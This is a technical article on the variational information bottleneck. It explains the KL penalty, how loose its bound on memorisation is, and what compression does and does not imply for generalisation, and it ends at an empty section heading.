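# The variational information bottleneck as a regulariser against memorisation

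## Memorisation and the information bottleneck idea

A variational information bottleneck is a noisy layer inside a neural network, together with a penalty on how much information about the input passes through it. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) introduced the usual form of the method. Practitioners use it as a regulariser, to make the network do better on new data. They hope that a network that can carry less detail about each input will be less able to memorise its training set. Two questions are whether the penalty prevents memorisation and how much it reduces accuracy. The first is harder to answer, because researchers use "memorisation" to mean at least four different things, and the quantity the penalty acts on is not quite any of them.

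### Four things called memorisation

*Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, calls memorisation a vague concept and divides its definitions into those about generalisation and those about security. A slightly finer division is more useful here.

The clearest case of memorisation is a network that fits wrong or random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after giving every training image a random label. Inception, a convolutional network, reached 100% accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% on test images, which is chance level. On ImageNet, with a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception model fitted 95.2% of random labels. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the network must have stored which image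 goes with which label. Familiar regularisers did not reliably prevent this. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, Inception and plain fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly, though AlexNet, an older design, failed to converge.

Many people use "memorisation" more loosely, to mean a large generalisation gap, which is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. This gap can be large even when every label is correct. In the same experiments, a fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained on the true labels, classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but only 52.39% of the test images. Inception was also perfect in training and got 85.75% of the test images right. These are gaps in accuracy, and an overconfident network's loss gap can grow while its accuracy gap stays the same. Fitting random labels guarantees a large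 gap because, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, such labels force the test error up whatever the network does.

In meta-learning, a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. Memorisation here means that the model ignores those examples because it has stored the training tasks. *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that should learn to judge how far an object has been rotated, but instead stores the reference pose of each training object and does not use the examples of a new object. Such a model can do well on new pictures of the training objects, so an ordinary generalisation gap may not appear.

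Researchers in privacy and copyright use "memorisation" to mean that a model reveals its training data. The model may reproduce the data word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, recovered a near-perfect copy of the first *Harry Potter* book from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with only the opening words as a prompt. Or an attacker may learn only that a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in the training set, which is called membership inference. Membership inference gets easier as the generalisation gap widens. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) reported this link, and *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) finds it for most of the attacks it compares. But a small gap does not guarantee privacy.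 Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, found that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary for such an attack, because some training records have an unusual influence even on a model that generalises well, and an attacker can find those records.

### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

The bottleneck works with none of these directly. It works with information in Shannon's sense, and three definitions cover what is needed.

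The entropy of a random variable measures how uncertain its value is. In bits, it is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions that it takes, on average, to pin the value down:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty when one learns the value of another variable:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X|Z) = \sum_{x,z} p(x,z)\log_2\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}$$

It is zero when the two variables are independent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same values:

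$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_z p(z)\log_2\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}$$

It is zero when they are identical, positive otherwise, and generally changes if one swaps p and q. The definitions meet in an identity on which the rest of the subject depends:

$$I(X;Z) = \sum_x p(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The information Z carries about X is the average distance between the distribution of Z for a single input and the distribution of Z over all inputs.

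Suppose we pick a photograph X at random from two of cats and two of dogs, and let Y be the animal it shows. Then H(X) is 2 bits and H(Y) is 1 bit. If a code Z names the exact photograph, Z has one fixed value for each photograph, and across all photographs each of its four values has probability 1/4. The KL divergence between p(z|x) and p(z) is therefore log₂ 4 = 2 bits for every photograph, so I(X;Z) is 2 bits. If Z names only the animal, I(X;Z) is 1 bit. Both codes determine the animal, so I(Z;Y) is 1 bit for each.

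### A noisy layer

A stochastic layer turns an input into a distribution and draws a vector from it, whereas an ordinary layer produces one fixed vector. In the usual version, an encoder computes a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each component, and the code is z = μ(x) + σ(x)·ε, where ε is fresh Gaussian noise. The rest of the network, the decoder, receives only z. If the noise is large compared with the distance between two inputs' means, the distributions of their codes overlap and the decoder often cannot distinguish the two inputs.

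The noise is added partly to keep the mutual information between the input and the layer finite. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019) point out in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* that when the input is continuous and the layer deterministic, this quantity is infinite for almost any choice of weights. Penalising it would then be useless.

Given the input, the code does not depend on the label. One writes this as the chain Y – X – Z, or p(z|x,y) = p(z|x). Two consequences follow. The code cannot contain more information about the label than the input did, so I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). And the information in the code splits into two parts:

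$$I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)$$

The last term is the residual information, which is what the code still carries about the input once the label is known. For the code that names the photograph, the sum is 2 = 1 + 1, and for the code that names the animal, it is 1 = 1 + 0. A classifier does not need the residual bit, which only separates one cat from the other. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning language models with private records, describes memorisation as "the fit of what records do not share". This is a similar idea, but it concerns the trained model rather than the code.

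### The objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a principled way to compress a signal without deciding by hand which of its features matter. Their example is speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than the sound wave and loses nothing about the words, but it does lose the speaker's identity, so what counts as good compression depends on what one wants to know. Their answer was to name a second variable Y and keep only what bears on it. In the notation above, one looks for the encoder p(z|x) that maximises

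$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The objective rewards a code for being informative about the label and penalises it for being informative about the input, and β sets the relative weight of the two terms. Alemi and colleagues put β on the input term, so a larger β means more compression, whereas Tishby and colleagues put it on the label term and minimised I(X;Z) − βI(Z;Y), so a larger β means less. Comparing β values across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one follows.

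With the four photographs, the code that names the photograph scores 1 − 2β, the code that names the animal scores 1 − β, and a constant code, which ignores the input, scores 0. The animal code scores highest for any β between 0 and 1. Above 1 the constant code scores highest, and the layer has collapsed. The limit cannot be higher than 1 for any data set, because I(Z;Y) never exceeds I(X;Z), and noisy labels lower it.

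Random codes can do better than any deterministic one, as Achille and Soatto (2016) remark in *Information Dropout* about guessing a random bit from a noisy observation. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020) give formulas for this case in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*. For example, let Y be a fair coin toss and X a report of it that is wrong one time in ten. A code that copies X exactly carries 1 bit about X and 0.53 bits about Y. A code that flips X one time in ten carries 0.53 bits about X and 0.32 bits about Y. If the score is the information about Y minus β times the information about X, then at β = 0.55 the exact copy scores −0.02, a constant code scores 0, and the noisy copy scores about +0.03.

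The objective may not discourage memorisation when some labels are wrong. Suppose one of the two cats in the photographs is labelled "dog", and Y is now the label as given. A code that reproduces the given labels, including the mistake, sends three photographs to one value and one to the other. It carries 0.81 bits about the input, less than the 1 bit carried by the code for the true animal, and its residual information is zero. It also fits the labels perfectly, while the code for the true animal carries only 0.31 bits about them. For every β between 0 and 1, the objective computed on these four photographs favours the code that has memorised the mistake.

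The encoder's weights now hold the exception. The chain Y – X – Z describes an encoder whose weights are already fixed, so it leaves out how the training labels shaped those weights. The information in the weights, which is the mutual information between the learned parameters and the training set, covers this influence. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) gives Brown and colleagues' definition of memorisation in these terms, as the information that a model holds about its training sample once the distribution behind the sample is known. The objective above does not limit this information.

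In one respect, the toy case makes memorisation easier than it is in practice. Four photographs in a list can be grouped one way as easily as another, but a real encoder has to compute its code from pixels. To group one cat with the dogs, it must respond to fine details that the layer's noise may blur. Only experiments can show how much protection this gives.

### From a principle to a trainable layer

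For seventeen years the objective was mostly out of reach for the kind of data that neural networks handle. Tishby and colleagues had an exact description of the best encoder. With β as above, it satisfies

$$p(z|x) \propto p(z)\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|z)\big)\Big)$$

so an input goes most often to code values whose label predictions resemble its own. Since p(z) and p(y|z) depend on the encoder in turn, one starts from a guess and updates the three distributions one after another until they settle. Every round involves sums over all possible inputs, and the true p(y|x) for each. Tishby and colleagues therefore assumed finite sets and a known joint distribution. That is workable for a modest table of word counts. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰ possible values. And anyone who did know p(y|x) for all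 of them would, as Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei observe, have little left to learn.

For continuous variables the sums become integrals, which usually have no closed form. *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solved the case where input and label are jointly Gaussian. The best code is then a linear projection of the input plus noise, which is of little use for tasks such as image classification. According to *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck*, nearly the only cases anyone could compute were variables with few discrete values and jointly Gaussian variables.

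In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed the bottleneck as a theory of deep networks. They treated the layers as a chain in which each layer can lose information about the label but not add any, and argued that a network must compress its input to generalise. They reported no experiments, and their iterative algorithm was infeasible at the scale of a deep network.

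In 2016 three groups found a way round this. The method replaces p(y|z) and p(z) with distributions that are easier to handle. Each replacement errs in a known direction, so the result is a bound on the true objective, and this bound can be optimised. Chalk, Marre and Tkacik (2016) published such a bound in May, in *Relevant sparse codes with variational information bottleneck*, and used it to find sparse features in small image patches, with kernel methods for the nonlinear cases. In November Achille and Soatto arrived at a closely related loss by multiplying a layer's activations by noise, and showed that dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a special case. In December Alemi and colleagues used neural networks for both encoder and decoder, with a standard Gaussian as the fixed prior in place of p(z). They trained the model by ordinary stochastic gradient descent,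 which made the method usable on large image collections.

Most later work builds on that version or variants of it. For example, *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (El Zein, Kumar and Henderson, 2026) places a bottleneck between the frozen body of a trained language model and its output layer to make copyrighted books harder to extract.

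## How the KL penalty bounds the information in a prediction

The variational method replaces two distributions that nobody can compute for images, the distribution of codes p(z) and the label probabilities p(y|z). Both follow from the encoder and the data,

$$p(z)=\int p(x)\,p(z|x)\,dx \qquad\quad p(y|z)=\frac{1}{p(z)}\int p(x)\,p(y|x)\,p(z|x)\,dx$$

but the integrals run over every possible image. Alemi and colleagues use the decoder q(y|z) and the fixed prior r(z) in their place, and the resulting bound has two halves, one for each replacement.

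### The label term becomes cross-entropy

The information that the code carries about the label is the label's entropy minus the uncertainty that remains once the code is known:

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y|z)\big]$$

The average runs over inputs, their labels and the codes drawn for them. Multiplying and dividing by q(y|z) inside the logarithm gives

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y|z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|z)\,\|\,q(y|z)\big)$$

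A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving out the last term can only lower the total:

$$I(Z;Y) \ge H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y|z)\big]$$

H(Y) depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The other term, with its sign reversed, is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. This half of the method is therefore ordinary training with a noisy layer in the middle. The bound is exact when the decoder's probabilities equal p(y|z). With a worse decoder, it understates how much information the code carries about the label. For example, a code that names the animal in each of the four photographs of cats and dogs carries 1 bit. If the decoder gives the right animal a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy is 0.15 bits, so the bound is only 0.85 bits.

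Cross-entropy also limits how often the network is wrong. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) show in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* that if the cross-entropy is H nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), a label drawn from the decoder's probabilities is wrong with probability at most 1 − e^(−H). At 0.1 nats, this bound is 9.5%.

The symbol Y can mean either the true label or the network's output, and the two satisfy different Markov chains. The true label depends on the code only through the input, which gives the chain Y – X – Z from before. The network's output depends on the input only through the code, which gives X – Z – Y. Wieczorek and Roth (2020), in *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck*, point out that the derivation assumes the first chain while the network satisfies the second, and that few joint distributions of three variables satisfy both.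 They prove that the cross-entropy still gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y) when the first chain fails, with extra slack from two terms that measure how far label and code depend on each other once the input is known. A simpler remedy for the present purpose is to write Ŷ for the network's prediction, as Kirsch and colleagues do, so that all four variables form the single chain Y – X – Z – Ŷ.

### The input term becomes a KL penalty

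Put the prior r(z) in place of p(z) in the identity for I(X;Z), and the average KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(z|x)}{p(z)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(z)}{r(z)}\Big] = I(X;Z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

In the last step, log p(z)/r(z) depends only on z, so averaging it over all inputs and their codes is the same as averaging it under p(z), which gives KL(p(z)‖r(z)). The left-hand side is the KL penalty. It equals I(X;Z) plus this divergence, which is never negative, so the penalty can never be smaller than I(X;Z).

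*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003) and notes that it is tight when the prior equals the true distribution of codes. *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) labels the two parts "global information" and "global prior mismatch".

The mismatch changes during training because p(z) depends on the encoder. Gradient descent can therefore lower the penalty either by compression, which makes the codes carry less information about their inputs, or by rearranging the codes so that their combined distribution looks more like a standard Gaussian. *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) describes the gap as "an uncontrolled regularization beyond the IB objective", and cites work by Tschannen and colleagues in which effects of this kind could dominate performance. When a network with the penalty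 beats one without it, the improvement may come from the Gaussian shape rather than the lost information.

Rescaling the code changes the KL penalty but not the mutual information. If every code, noise included, is multiplied by ten, the decoder can divide by ten and lose nothing. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, prove more generally that mutual information does not change under any smooth one-to-one transformation of the code. The KL penalty changes because it compares the code with a standard Gaussian, whose width is fixed.

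### From the code to the prediction

The step from code to prediction uses the data-processing inequality, which holds that no computation on a variable can add information about where the variable came from. The proof takes one line. Write the information that Z and Ŷ jointly carry about X in two ways:

$$I(X;Z) + I(X;\hat{Y}|Z) = I(X;\hat{Y}) + I(X;Z|\hat{Y})$$

The decoder receives only the code, so a prediction tells an observer who already has the code nothing more about the input, and I(X;Ŷ|Z) = 0. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Together with the bound on the code, this gives

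$$I(X;\hat{Y}) \;\le\; I(X;Z) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)$$

Ŷ can be a label, a full list of class probabilities, a paragraph of text, or anything else that the network computes from z. For a ten-class classifier that returns only a label, the bound often adds nothing, because one of ten labels can carry at most about 3.3 bits. The bound is more useful when the output can carry more information.

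The X in this chain is the network's input, not the training set, so the bound does not cover training text memorised in the weights. For example, a decoder's weights could store 1,024 paragraphs of training text, and the encoder could use the code to pick one of them. Picking one takes 10 bits, so each output carries at most 10 bits about the input, even though it copies a training paragraph word for word.

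### The Gaussian penalty and the training loop

Two choices make the penalty cheap. The components of the Gaussian encoder are independent, and the prior is a standard Gaussian. For one component, the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

$$-\ln\sigma - \frac{(z-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{z^2}{2}$$

When z comes from the encoder, (z − μ)² averages σ² and z² averages μ² + σ². Independent components simply add up, so for a code with K components

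$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\ln\sigma_k^2\big)$$

The result is in nats, and dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts it to bits. *CyIN* (2026), a paper on learning from several kinds of data at once, derives the penalty in the same way, working out one dimension and treating the rest as independent. The sum is zero only when every mean is 0 and every σ is 1, which is collapse. Moving a mean from 0 to 2 adds 2 nats, and moving it from 0 to 4 adds 8. Once σ is well below 1, each halving of σ adds about one bit.

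The complete training loss over N examples is

$$J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[-\log q(y_n\,|\,z_n)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\Big), \qquad z_n = \mu(x_n)+\sigma(x_n)\,\varepsilon$$

The expression for z on the right is the reparameterisation trick, which Alemi and colleagues took from Kingma and Welling's work on variational autoencoders. The trick is needed because the network draws z at random from a distribution set by its own weights, and backpropagation can't differentiate through a random draw directly. It moves the randomness into ε, which comes from a standard Gaussian with no trainable parameters. Given ε, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, with derivative 1 with respect to μ and ε with respect to σ, so backpropagation works as usual. One draw per example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient.

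A training step then runs as follows.

1. Take a small batch of inputs with their labels.
2. Run the encoder on each input to get μ and σ.
3. Draw ε from a standard Gaussian and set z = μ + σε.
4. Run the decoder on z and compute the cross-entropy against the label.
5. Compute the KL penalty from μ and σ with the closed formula.
6. Add β times the penalty to the cross-entropy, average over the batch, and update the weights of encoder and decoder by gradient descent.

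On MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues used an encoder with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, a 256-component code, and a decoder with a single linear layer and a softmax. They trained for 200 passes over the data in batches of 100, with no other regulariser. They shifted the function that produces σ, the standard deviation of the noise, so that σ began near 0.007. This noise level alone adds about 4.5 nats per component to the penalty, which therefore starts at well over 1,600 bits and falls during training. For ImageNet they started σ near 1, where the noise level adds almost nothing to the penalty. *Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* also recommends starting with little noise, because heavy noise makes it hard to tell which way to adjust the weights.

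### Two inputs and one bit

Suppose that there are only two inputs, equally likely, and a code with one component. The encoder gives one input the mean +2 and the other −2, both with σ = 0.5. The penalty is the same for each:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(4+0.25-1-\ln 0.25\big) = 2.32 \text{ nats} = 3.34 \text{ bits}$$

A code can carry at most 1 bit about which of two inputs produced it, and this code carries almost exactly that because the means are eight standard deviations apart. The other 2.34 bits of the KL penalty are slack, because the overall distribution of codes is far from the prior. The codes form two narrow humps at +2 and −2, while the prior is one broad hump at 0, where almost no codes fall.

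Other codes for the same two inputs give quite different amounts of slack.

| Means | σ | KL penalty (bits) | Information in the code (bits) | Slack (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 0.5 | 12.00 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| ±2 | 0.5 | 3.34 | 1.00 | 2.34 |
| ±0.97 | 0.24 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| ±0.89 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code with means ±0.97 is the ±2 code with its means and noise both scaled down by about half. It separates the inputs just as well, but its KL penalty is 1.3 bits lower. An encoder can therefore reduce its penalty substantially without losing any information about the input, so a falling penalty during training is weak evidence of compression. The code with means ±0.89 is noisier, and a decoder would mistake one input for the other about 2% of the time.

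The gap between the KL penalty and the true information can also change which code scores best. Suppose the two inputs have different labels, β is 0.5, and the decoder is ideal. Under the exact objective, the clean ±0.97 code scores 0.50 and the noisier one 0.46. With the KL penalty, the clean code scores −0.02, which is worse than ignoring the input, and the noisier code scores 0.33. The prior therefore pushes the encoder toward more noise than is optimal under the exact objective. The extra noise may well reduce overfitting, but the trade-off between compression and prediction does not explain that benefit.

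### Reading β, and letting it go to zero

Many papers, including *Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal*, follow Tishby and colleagues in putting β on the label term. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so β = 0.01 here is β = 100 in those papers. Better results "at large β" in such a paper may therefore be better results with hardly any bottleneck. A program that averages the KL over 256 components, instead of summing them as the formula does, effectively divides the β used here by 256.

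As β goes to 0, the loss stops rewarding the encoder for keeping noise, and the noise only makes it harder for the decoder to fit the training set. Alemi and colleagues saw σ shrink toward zero in this limit, which left a nearly deterministic network. On ImageNet, their 1,024-component code measured over 10,000 bits at β = 0, compared with about 45 bits at β = 0.01.

The bound still holds at β = 0, but it is too loose to be useful. As *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) explains, when X is one of n equally likely training examples, no layer can carry more than log₂ n bits of information about it. For a million training images, that limit is about 20 bits, so a bound of 10,000 bits is at least 9,980 bits too high.

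### When the bound applies

**The bound is guaranteed only if the noise is kept when the network is used.** Many implementations sample codes during training but pass the means to the decoder afterwards. The means and variances carry at least as much information about the input as a sampled code does, and usually more. *λ-VAE* (2026) derives this gap for Gaussian encoders, and it can be large. For the same two inputs, with means ±0.1 and σ = 1, the penalty is 0.007 bits, so a sampled code carries almost no information about the input. Without the noise, the codes are exactly +0.1 and −0.1, so a decoder that picks the likelier input by the sign of the code is always right, and its prediction carries a full bit.

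Running without noise is common. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) calls a deterministic function at test time the typical case for deep networks, even where training used randomness such as dropout. Alemi and colleagues ran their adversarial tests, which use images altered to fool the classifier, both with sampled codes and with σ set to zero, and found no noticeable difference. El Zein and colleagues train their bottleneck for language models with random draws, but at inference they use the means of the Gaussians and fixed weights for combining them. The inequality above therefore does not cover the model they tested, and their layer makes books harder to extract because of how training shaped it.

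Averaging predictions over several codes also weakens the guarantee. Alemi and colleagues often averaged over 12 codes per image. Twelve independent codes can carry up to twelve times as much information about the image as one, so the upper bound on the information in the averaged prediction is twelve times higher.

For the KL penalty to bound the information in a prediction, every path to the output has to pass through the code Z. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry features from an early layer directly to a late one. If a skip connection delivers features S to the decoder, the data-processing inequality gives only I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z,S), and a penalty on Z does not limit S. *Building The Ph(ysical)AI Layer Of Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes this problem in a model that rebuilds signals from tokens compressed 64-fold. With every skip connection in place, the decoder could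 "bypass the bottleneck entirely". With none, reconstruction was infeasible. The model therefore omits the connections from the raw samples and the first layer, and keeps two from features already compressed 4-fold and 16-fold. This is a sensible compromise, but a KL penalty on the tokens alone would not limit the information in those two paths.

The bound is an average over a distribution of inputs, which has to be specified. A few inputs can use far more information than the average. If 99% of inputs have a KL of 1 bit and the remaining 1% have 100 bits, the penalty is just under 2 bits. Unusual records most worry privacy researchers, and they are a small share of the inputs being averaged. The same closed formula gives the KL for each input separately, so anyone with a trained encoder can check the largest values as well as the mean.

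The distribution of X also determines what a given number of bits rules out. In the training loss, X ranges over the training examples, and 16 bits are enough to give each of MNIST's 60,000 examples its own code. Alemi and colleagues got their best MNIST results with a penalty somewhere between 10 and 100 bits. On ImageNet their penalty was 45 bits, more than twice the 20 or so needed to identify every training image. A limit of 45 bits would exclude nearly all the detail in a picture if X ranged over all possible photographs, but it is more than enough to distinguish a million training images. As far as the bound goes, a network could therefore give each training image its own code and attach any label to it. Some of the 45 bits are slack, so the code may carry less information, but the penalty alone can't show how much less.

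### Other ways to estimate the information in the code

Since the slack is the distance between the prior and the true distribution of codes, a prior closer to that distribution would tighten the bound. A Gaussian with a fitted mean and variance would lower the bound for the ±2 code from 3.34 bits to 2.04. The bound for its shrunken copy would also be 2.04, because fitting the variance removes the dependence on scale. In 2016, Chalk and colleagues used a product of Student t-distributions, which have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and learned the scale and shape of each during training. Learned mixtures of Gaussians, which can have several peaks, can come closer still to the true distribution.

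Poole and colleagues describe an upper bound that replaces the fixed prior with the mixture of code distributions for the other examples in the batch. Including the example itself in the mixture gives a lower bound instead, so the true value lies between the two. The lower bound can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, however much information the code carries. The upper bound becomes very loose when the batch is small and its codes lie far apart, because no other example's distribution then covers the code.

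*Nonlinear Information Bottleneck* uses the distances between every pair of codes:

$$I(X;Z) \le -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\exp\Big(-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x_i)\,\|\,p(z|x_j)\big)\Big)$$

For the ±2 code, the KL divergence between the two inputs' distributions is 32 nats, the exponential of −32 is practically zero, and the bound is 1.00 bit. Rescaling the code does not change the bound. For the noisier ±0.89 code, the bound is also 1.00 bit, but the true value is 0.91. The bound is exact when the codes have equal noise and fall into well-separated clusters, which the method often produces. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the square of the batch size, whereas the KL penalty needs only one per example. Small batches also give poor estimates when the code has many components, so an earlier version of the paper recommends a separate, larger batch for this term.

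The same work raises a problem that no better bound can fix. When the input fully determines the label, as in most classification data sets, a single code is optimal for every β between 0 and 1. In the example of the four photographs, the code that names the animal was optimal throughout. Changing β should therefore give no gradual trade-off, only a jump to collapse. The later version of the method penalises the square of I(X;Z), which restores a different best code for each β. Networks trained with the ordinary KL penalty do change gradually with β. In the two-input example, this happens because the slack in the bound makes the penalty larger for clean codes than for noisy ones.

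Fischer (2020), in *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck*, penalises the residual information I(X;Z|Y) in place of I(X;Z). The method replaces the prior r(z) with a learned distribution b(z|y), one for each label:

$$I(X;Z|Y) \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{p(z|x)}{b(z|y)}\Big]$$

The slack has the same form as before, but is now the average distance between b(z|y) and the true distribution of codes for that label. If the inputs at +2 and −2 have different labels, each label has its own hump, and both the residual information and the bound are zero. If they share a label, one Gaussian again has to cover two humps, and the bound returns to 2.04 bits.

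*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that a prior that ignores the label gives a looser bound on the residual information than one that depends on it. Fischer sees a practical advantage in the residual having a natural target of zero. Whether 12 bits in the code is too many or too few depends on the task, whereas any residual above zero is information the code holds beyond the label. However, the target is relative to the training labels. If a cat is labelled as a dog in the training set, a code that has learned that label can still have zero residual information, so the penalty measured on the training data would not discourage it.

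Fischer weights the label term with a parameter γ, and β here equals 1/(1 + γ). Fischer argues that γ = 1, or β = 0.5, is right when each input has one definite label. A β of 0.01 corresponds to γ = 99, which related papers often write as ρ = ln γ ≈ 4.6.

*Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* (2024) changes the bound on I(Z;Y), the information the representation carries about the label. The usual derivation drops H(Y) because it is constant. The paper replaces it with the entropy of the decoder's predictions, which training can change, so the loss gains a term that in effect rewards less confident predictions. The bound on I(X;Z) stays the same.

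The substitutes that need the least computation drop the learned σ. Kirsch and colleagues add fixed-size Gaussian noise to an ordinary layer and penalise how spread out its activations are. They choose a noise variance of 1/(2πe), about 0.06, because the entropy of the noise is then zero. This makes the entropy of the noisy code an upper bound on its residual information. One can bound that entropy using the variance of each component, the variance within each class, or, most simply, the average of ‖Z‖², the squared length of the code.

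The noise is also essential here. In a toy experiment, Kirsch and colleagues found that a network without noise could lower the entropy of its activations by shrinking them, with no effect on training error until the computer ran out of numerical precision. With noise, error rose as the entropy approached zero.

The ‖Z‖² penalty is closely related to the Gaussian KL. If σ is held constant in the closed formula, training can change only the term equal to half the sum of the squared means. The penalty can be added to a standard network with one line of code, and Kirsch and colleagues tested it with ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Unlike the KL penalty, it cannot be interpreted in bits. The weight on ‖Z‖² does not correspond to any fixed β, so its results cannot be placed on the same scale as those from the KL penalty.

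## What theory and measurement say about compression and generalisation

The KL penalty limits I(X;Z), the information that the code Z carries about the input X. People who use the penalty against memorisation hope that it also limits the generalisation gap. Learning theory supports this hope if the encoder is fixed before the training data are drawn, but not if the encoder is trained on the same data as the rest of the network, as it normally is.

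### Counting clusters instead of networks

Bounds on the gap often start from a finite list of classifiers. If a learner picks one from a list of |H| after seeing n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new data exceeds its training error rate by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The more classifiers a learning algorithm can choose from, the more likely it is that a bad one does well on the training set by luck. A neural network can represent so many functions that a generalisation bound based on this count is useless as it stands.

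*Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) explains how compression might shorten the list. An input with entropy H(X) falls almost always in a "typical set" of about 2^H(X) values. The code sorts these values into clusters. If each cluster holds about 2^H(X|Z) inputs, there are about 2^I(X;Z) clusters. A two-class decoder gives each cluster one label, so the number of possible decoders is 2 raised to the power 2^I(X;Z). The logarithm in the bound removes the outer exponent and leaves, up to a constant,

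$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;Z)} + \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, Amichai Painsky and Naftali Tishby proposed this bound in a 2019 manuscript, which became part of Shwartz-Ziv's dissertation, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022). If it held for trained networks, removing one bit from the code would tighten the bound as much as doubling the training set. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST and δ = 0.05, a 10-bit code would limit the generalisation gap to 9 percentage points and a 12-bit code to 18. From 17 bits upwards the limit exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. For ImageNet, the limit reaches 100% at about 21 bits. Alemi and colleagues measured a penalty of 45 bits on ImageNet, although the penalty overstates the information in the code.

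Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) point out in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* that the argument needs repair even for an encoder that never sees the training data. Typical sets are defined in the limit of very long sequences, but the entropy also grows in that limit, which makes the bound meaningless. Their example is an input made of 2³⁰ binary components, each equal to 1 with probability 2⁻³⁰. Its entropy is about 31 bits, and a typical input has exactly one component equal to 1. But the probability of two or more is 26%, and there are about 2⁵⁹ ways to place just two.

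Their corrected result is that, for an input of entropy H and a target gap of ε,

$$n \ge \frac{2^{6H/\epsilon} + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}$$

examples are enough. The proof ignores every input whose probability is below a small threshold. Few inputs lie above the threshold, so there are few ways to label them. The inputs below it have a small total probability, so their labels hardly matter. One can apply the result to a code by treating the code as the input.

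The 1/ε in the exponent makes the bound much larger, and no better proof can remove it. Suppose an input takes one common value 99% of the time and otherwise takes one of about 2⁹² equally likely rare values. Its entropy is only 1 bit, but a learner that assumes nothing about the labels would have to see about half of the rare values to guarantee an error below 0.5%.

### An encoder that overfits with a one-bit code

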